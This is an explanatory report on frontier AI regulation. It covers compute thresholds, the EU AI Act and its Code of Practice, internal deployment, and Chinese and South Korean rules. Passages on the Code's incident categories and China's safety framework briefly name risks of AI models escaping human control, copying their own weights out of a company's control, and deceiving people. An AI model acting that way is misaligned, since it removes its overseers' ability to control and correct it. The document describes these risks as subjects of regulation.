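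The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies began signing at the Seoul summit that same month, went furthest. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The company also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below those thresholds. Biden's order gave no official the power to require that. Signatories outside the United States included Zhipu AI in China and Naver in South Korea.

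But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. CSIS counts the Seoul text, which has no protection for whistleblowers, among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compared. Compliance has been uneven. One tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The promise to write and publish a framework has outlasted the executive order because legislators in California and New York later made it compulsory.

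### Where the threshold of 10^26 came from

The order's most influential part was its computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which was meant to be provisional. The order does not explain why this figure was chosen. It was apparently set to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. The best evidence for this is the Commerce Department's statement in the Federal Register in September 2024 that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same figure as an option in July 2023.

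GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. The American threshold was nearly five times that. European legislators were writing their rules for general-purpose models at about the same time. CSIS describes the order as a benchmark for them, but they set their threshold at 10^25, about half of GPT-4's total. A model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 therefore fell into the EU's strictest tier from the start, but didn't reach the American threshold.

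Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to be above 10^26. It came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so the order probably never applied to a finished model that the public could use. However, the reporting duty also covered plans and training in progress, so xAI may well have had something to report earlier.

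Later rules and bills also used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047 combined it with a training cost of $100 million, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act had the same conditions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models", according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. For SB 53, California's next attempt, a committee of the California Assembly proposed adding annual revenue of $100 million to the compute threshold to avoid burdening start-ups, and the final law raised this to $500 million. New York then adopted California's version. Neither state copied the order's lower threshold for biological models.

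Some legislators have tried spending thresholds instead of compute thresholds. Michigan's HB 4668 would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent $100 million on models in the previous year. Compute is still the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank.

### How many models are above the thresholds

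As of May 2026, CSIS, drawing on Epoch AI's data, counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are almost certainly too low, because a list that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2025 already had 33 models at or above 10^25. Epoch AI thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not be sure.

The two counts also disagree about which models exceed the American threshold. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4, which CSIS does not name, above it, at 1.5 × 10^26. These differences are within the margin of error. Developers often treat exactly how much compute they used as proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so outsiders have to infer it. If they know the number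 of chips and the length of the training run, they can calculate it. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests, using models of known size as a guide.

When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which would change the model's legal status in California. In its wider database, Epoch AI describes its "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

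Training compute is even harder to estimate for newer models. Many of them are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a high score may reflect computation during use rather than training. Epoch AI does not apply its method to these models, and it lists OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a figure. This probably explains why, in the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

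In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth, and the totals depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer later makes from it.

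A regulator is better placed than an outside researcher because it can ask developers for their figures, but it still has to trust the answers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

### Is training compute a good test of danger?

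Critics, including the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the thresholds while Commerce was still consulting on its rule (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The case against the thresholds became stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones at a reported cost of $6 million. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

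The cost figure is misleading because the whole effort, including hundreds of experiments, seems to have cost much more, according to CSIS. But most of those experiments do not count towards the thresholds. New York's legislators tried to close the gap by covering distilled models (those that learn from a larger model's outputs) that cost more than $5 million, but later dropped the clause. CSIS thinks they probably realized that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the clause would not cover.

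Developers have also shifted resources from pretraining, in which a language model first learns from a huge body of text, to the later training that improves its reasoning and behaviour. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training probably yields more capability per unit of compute. If OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier releases, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Instead, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pretraining compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

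Careful drafting addresses part of this objection. Commerce's proposed rule, like California's statute, counted reinforcement learning as training, so a developer could not avoid either by moving work out of pretraining. But a model may also perform much better if it is allowed to work on a problem for longer when people use it, and the compute used then adds nothing to its training total. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that thresholds may become less useful for this reason. The trend could partly reverse, however. Transformer reported that the cost of further training was rising fast and that new data centres might make very large pretraining runs attractive again.

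Some dangerous models might not need much compute. Governor Newsom gave this reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. The obvious example is a model trained on viral genomes. Biden's order tried to cover such models with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. The state laws have no such threshold, which is a real loss of coverage.

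Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and make only modest claims for thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is good enough to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that regulators who use it don't have to measure a model again each time someone fine-tunes it. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes reliance on thresholds but agrees that they remain a useful pre-screen. Alternatives take more work to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* would define frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, but someone would have to run those tests to find out who is covered. Under a compute threshold, a short calculation is enough for a small company to establish that it isn't covered.

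Compute thresholds are much better at excluding harmless developers than at catching every dangerous model. The usual remedy is to let officials adjust what is covered. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the American thresholds regularly, although the department's one proposal left 10^26 unchanged. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker arrangement for SB 53, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but a new law would have been needed to cover them.

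Officials with the power to adjust a threshold would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Epoch AI's projections support raising it, because otherwise a rule written for a handful of models will soon apply to hundreds, while DeepSeek's results support lowering it. Because a single threshold cannot address both concerns, the power to designate individual models matters more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

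## 2021 to 2026: the European Union's risk tiers and its rules for the largest models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act as a product-safety law in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), builds on the framework that the EU already uses for goods such as toys and lifts, and its first stated purpose is to improve the functioning of the EU's single market. Product-safety law mostly takes effect when a company offers something for sale. This suits hiring tools and medical devices better than frontier models, which a developer can train and then use for months before selling. Some of the largest uncertainties about the Act result from this mismatch.

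### Four tiers by use

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by what people use them for, and bans the uses in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

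The ninth ban, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), targets a specific use of AI but can also apply to general-purpose tools. A company breaks the law by selling an app intended to "undress" people in photographs, or by selling an ordinary image generator without reasonable safeguards if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

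Most of the requirements apply to the second tier, high-risk systems. For example, the developer of software that sorts job applicants' CVs must manage risks throughout the software's life, train it on data that meets quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The software must also be accurate, robust and secure. Before selling it, the developer must confirm that it meets these requirements, in most cases by its own assessment, and register it in an EU database. An employer who uses the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to supervise it.

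A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, such as hiring, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The two groups now have different deadlines.

The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and a company that offers an image generator must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into the minimal tier and carries almost no duties, though companies must help staff who work with AI understand it. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but legislators weakened this in 2026, and companies now only have to take measures to support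 it.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The 2021 draft assigned a system to a risk tier according to its intended purpose, which is clear for a CV sorter. A large language model can sort CVs, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer may have none of these uses in mind. If the developer's intentions decided the tier, the high-risk rules would not apply to the model. If every possible use counted, the developer would have to satisfy those rules for hiring, policing and medicine at once. Meanwhile, a small firm that built a CV sorter on top of the model would be responsible for a component it could not examine.

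The tiers also left a gap in the harms they covered. The danger that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen comes from what the model can do. It has no obvious place in a scheme based on intended uses, because no developer intends that use.

Member states disagreed about the remedy, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves, favouring codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the Act was ready for signature in June 2024 (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Under the compromise, the duties on models are binding, but the Act states them in a few lines and leaves the detail to a voluntary code.

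The legislators separated models from systems in the AI Act. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 97*). A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore has one set of duties for the model and another for the chatbot.

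### What every provider owes

In its guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only a guide, because a model above it could fall outside the definition if it did only one narrow task, and a model below it could fall inside if it had broad abilities.

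The duties belong to the "provider", the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters. As the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out, each provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office to see on request
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
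- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

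Most firms that fine-tune someone else's model do not take on these duties. The Commission treats such a firm as a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then the firm has to document only its own changes. The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which gives Meta two extra years for Llama 3.1 405B, although that model is well above the threshold for systemic risk.

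### From a compute threshold to a systemic-risk model

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show this directly, so under Article 51 officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text. Companies plan large training runs long in advance, so the notice may fall due well before a run ends. The reports that President Biden required from American developers were similar in this respect, and they didn't involve asking for permission either.

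In the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. A plausible case would be a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 that performs far below the most advanced models, which the test uses for comparison. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties count as having applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before starting safety work risks having breached them. The Commission may receive many of these arguments, since more than a hundred models are forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

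The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, results on standard tests and reach. A model's reach is presumed to be large if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with only about a third of the threshold amount of computation, is an obvious candidate for designation. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. It can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months.

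The provider of a model in this class has four further duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists theft, accidental leaks and attempts to get round safety measures among the threats to consider.

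### The Code of Practice

The four duties don't specify how many tests a provider must run or how soon it must report a death. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides such details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

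A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and then to take each model through the same steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them and report to the AI Office. It must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
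- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, it must consider the sources of risk, and the Code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as one.

The signatory decides what risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and leave a margin for error. The signatory has promised not to continue developing, releasing or using the model if the risk is unacceptable. Companies made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in 2024, but no regulator could enforce it.

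Signatories to the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model whose risks it has already found acceptable. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could become important, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and the companies decide how much access and money to offer.

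The results go into a "model report" for the AI Office. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum by Pistillo (2025) for the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the report must cover how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The company prepares the report before releasing the model but does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

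Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

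A power cut comes before a death in this order, probably because infrastructure failures and stolen weights can go on to hurt many more people if nobody acts. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The Commission has since published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

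By the start of August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed.

The Act still binds Meta, which has to prove compliance by other means, as xAI does for transparency and copyright. Signing does not guarantee safety from prosecution, because the codes do not create a presumption that a signatory has complied with the Act, as the preamble to the 2026 amending law confirms. Only formal European standards can create that presumption, once they exist. Signing has smaller practical benefits. The AI Office gave signatories a year of leniency, which ended in August 2026, and the Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

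### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) stressed in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The AI Office's mildest power, under Article 91, is to demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

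Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the article doesn't make a recall, the strongest of these measures, depend on an evaluation, and requires only that it be necessary and appropriate, a condition that applies to all the measures. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers to address the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

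The "requests" in all three articles are backed by fines. Under Article 101, a company that refuses a request, gives misleading answers or breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for one with €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

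These powers are considerable, but they reflect the Act's origins in product law, since restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to models on the market. If officials learned of an alarming training run, they could ask questions and might be able to demand access, but Article 93 does not expressly empower them to halt the training.

### Are models used only inside a company covered?

The articles of the Act do not settle whether the rules apply to a model that its developer uses but never sells, and Pistillo calls this an open question. For example, a developer might train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have thousands of copies write software and run experiments for its next model. The question matters because companies already keep models to themselves for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

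The rules are fairly clear when a company is preparing a model for the EU market. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, including development before it goes on sale, so it cannot leave all its safety work until launch. It is harder to say how the rules apply to a model that never goes on sale.

The argument against coverage starts from the definition. The Act places duties on companies that put models on the market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, therefore describes the Act as covering only models placed on the EU market.

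Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise does not allow the internal-use exemption for systemic-risk models. It treats a model as on the market when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union".

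This reading has two weaknesses. A recital helps a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. And a company whose staff use the model only in California could argue that the phrase "in the Union" excludes it, although the Act also covers some systems whose output people use in the EU.

The exemption for scientific research causes the most difficulty, because the hypothetical model is doing research. Pistillo would apply the exemption only to systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A model that also handled the company's legal or personnel work would then not be exempt. But a developer could argue that a model used only to improve other models is doing only scientific research. An opponent could answer that building the company's next product is commercial work, and that the Commission's guidelines already treat a model as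 on the market if its internal use is essential to what the company sells.

The Act is better read as covering a systemic-risk model that a company uses day to day in its EU offices. The text is too uncertain to rely on for a model used only for AI research, mostly outside the EU, until the Court of Justice rules. California's legislators avoided this problem by naming internal use in SB 53.

### The AI Omnibus

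The EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for systems with a listed use, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late, some countries had yet to set up their authorities, and the burden of compliance had proved "heavier than expected".

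The delay will have effects after it ends, because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that lawfully starts selling a CV sorter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2030 without meeting the requirements. But if the system is meant for public authorities, the provider and the authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

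None of this changed the main rules for models. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the duty to notify, the four extra duties, the Commission's powers and the fines remain as they were in 2024, and the enforcement date is still 2 August 2026. The only change to the articles on models is procedural. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal validity by a formal act, and now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

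The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. The Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When supervising these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day until it complies.

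The articles on models contain no comparable right to enter a building. The AI Office can send inspectors to investigate a chatbot, but it has to request documents and access to investigate the underlying model. The difference may matter less than it seems, because officials can use what they find in an inspection for any purpose of the Act, including enforcing the rules on models. The right of entry also stops at the EU's borders, which is a larger obstacle because most of the leading developers work in the United States.

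### Criticism from industry and from safety researchers

Companies complain mainly about cost and uncertainty. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Google signed the Code but warned that the rules might slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

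The companies were largely right about high-risk systems, and the EU conceded as much a year later when it postponed those rules. The complaint is weaker for frontier models. Training with 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $10 million at 2023 prices, so the companies affected can generally afford to test what they build. The Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Kaplan had a point that the Code is much more specific than the Act, but without the Code, providers would have to guess what the Commission considers adequate, which would give them no more certainty. The cost could still be serious for smaller European developers that cross the threshold, and more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

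Safety researchers worry instead that the Code leaves each company to choose how much risk to accept, which was Miotti and Wasil's objection to voluntary policies in 2023. Two signatories could test similar models, set different limits for help with biological weapons, and both release their models in good faith. No one outside the company has to approve a release. Millions of people may be using a model by the time the AI Office reads the company's report and finds it unconvincing, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that the company has already published.

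In the Act's defence, no one yet knows how to write a better limit for a language model. The Act also differs from a voluntary policy because the Commission does not have to accept the company's judgement. It can bring in its own experts, test the model and require changes.

That answer depends on the AI Office having staff who can tell a sound safety case from a weak one, often within weeks, even though the companies it oversees pay far more. Legislators evidently saw the problem, since they added a clause to the Omnibus entitling the AI Office to adequate resources, but the clause leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

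## 2023 to 2026: China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea, Japan and Britain face the same difficulty as the EU, which is that the most capable models their people use come mostly from American companies. China has its own frontier developers, and Prabhakar and colleagues cite mid-2026 assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The four governments have made very different choices about law. Chinese officials review a chatbot before the public can use it, South Korea has risk tiers and a compute threshold, Japan relies on persuasion, and Britain tests models if their developers agree.

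### China's review before release

Chinese regulators have issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). The most important for makers of large models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China.

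Article 4 of the Measures mostly regulates content. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate anything that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also must not generate terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. The company must take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Article 9 makes the company responsible for what its model generates, as if it had produced the content itself.

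Article 17 controls release by requiring a company whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The phrase comes from 2018 internet rules and can describe almost any public chatbot. In practice, a filing works like an application for approval, because officials examine the company's documents, test the model and can keep the service closed until they are satisfied. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after officials had cleared it. The CAC reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

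The assessment has numerical pass marks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published them in February 2024 in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, and a national standard took over from that text in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct and seven the rights of individuals. The other two concern services, such as medical advice, that need unusually accurate answers. The developer has to run several tests:

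- It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

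The last test stops a developer from passing by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company sets comparable limits for itself. The Chinese committee could set pass marks for every company because people can read a thousand answers and count the bad ones. Nobody can measure the probability that a model escapes its developer's control this way. The Chinese system is therefore weak evidence that a licence based on catastrophic risk would work, though it shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch without destroying its industry.

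After launch, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. The CAC can also have others block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

### Catastrophic harm in the Chinese texts

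The 31 risks do not include pandemic pathogens or models that resist shutdown. The 2024 text does tell developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help criminals make biological or chemical weapons, but sets no pass mark for any of these.

The Cybersecurity Law is a statute and ranks above the Measures. China's legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It imposes no new duties on developers and does not define a dangerous model. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures, such as the disabling of critical infrastructure, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The fine applies regardless of a model's capabilities.

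Only the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and revised a year later, addresses loss of control in detail. It covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and systems that acquire resources or copy themselves outside human control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is advisory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

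China's binding rules therefore deal mainly with content, while its rules on catastrophic risks are voluntary. This is largely because the CAC already had staff, procedures and legal powers for reviewing online services that might sway public opinion. When chatbots arrived, extending that system was quicker than building another. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as state-centric, with security and social values as its priorities.

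This history explains why the review closely resembles the licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 but would often apply to the wrong models for their purposes. Whether a model needs clearance depends on the size and nature of its audience. A modest model behind a public homework app needs it, but a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and used only for its developer's own AI research would not, because Article 2 excludes organisations that do not offer a service to the public. The Measures also regulate services and do not address the publication of weights, so the weights of a chatbot that officials have checked carefully for domestic use can still circulate freely abroad.

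The review's focus could change fairly easily. TC260 could add questions about pathogens or tests for self-copying to its standard, and the CAC could enforce them through the existing procedure. That seems more likely than a comprehensive AI statute. Chinese scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

### South Korea's two sets of duties

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The chairman of the committee that cleared it for the final vote admitted it was unfinished, but wanted it "taken forward with the passenger doors open" and repaired later. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, described South Korea as the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. It was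 first only among countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since the start of January 2026.

The Act has no list of banned uses. Its upper tier is "high-impact" AI, a term Korean legislators borrowed from a Canadian bill that later lapsed. It means a system that is used in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loans, and the government can add others by decree. A company that offers such a system must have a risk management plan, be able to explain the system's results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records.

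The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has narrowed this tier through guidelines. The guidelines mostly exclude systems in which a person makes the final decision, and the ministry has said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated driving. The ministry has also changed whom the rules protect. If a firm buys software to sort job applicants, the ministry treats the firm as the "user" to whom the developer owes protection. The applicants are "affected persons", whom the guidelines only recommend considering. Under the EU's Act, by contrast, the firm has duties towards the applicants. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who gives this example, finds the Korean arrangement confused. He has campaigned for amendments and sits on the presidential council that demanded some of them, so he is hardly neutral, but his example follows from the ministry's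 definitions.

A separate provision, Article 32, deals with the most powerful systems. A system comes under it only if it meets three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights

Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science minister. According to Park, legislators drew partly on California's SB 1047 for this article. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the ministry also took account of the American threshold when it set South Korea's. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both sets of duties. For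 example, a hospital might use a frontier model to help allocate treatment.

The two extra conditions make Article 32 narrower than a plain compute threshold. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has to argue that it should be exempt from the heaviest duties. South Korea's definition includes the state of the technology and the breadth of the possible harm, so the ministry would presumably have to establish both before enforcing anything. A model released in 2025 might fall outside the definition only because newer models had overtaken it, even if it could still do as much damage.

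It is also unclear how many systems meet the first condition. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model did, although Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok 3 did. In 2026, Park found no Korean model above 10^26 and only a few American ones. He includes GPT-4.5 among the American models, at 3.8 × 10^26. That figure comes from Epoch AI's database and is about six times what Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Like other critics of compute thresholds, Park wants this one reconsidered because it leaves out computation during use.

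### Korean fines and the grace period

The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, or about $20,000. In the EU, a company with €50 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

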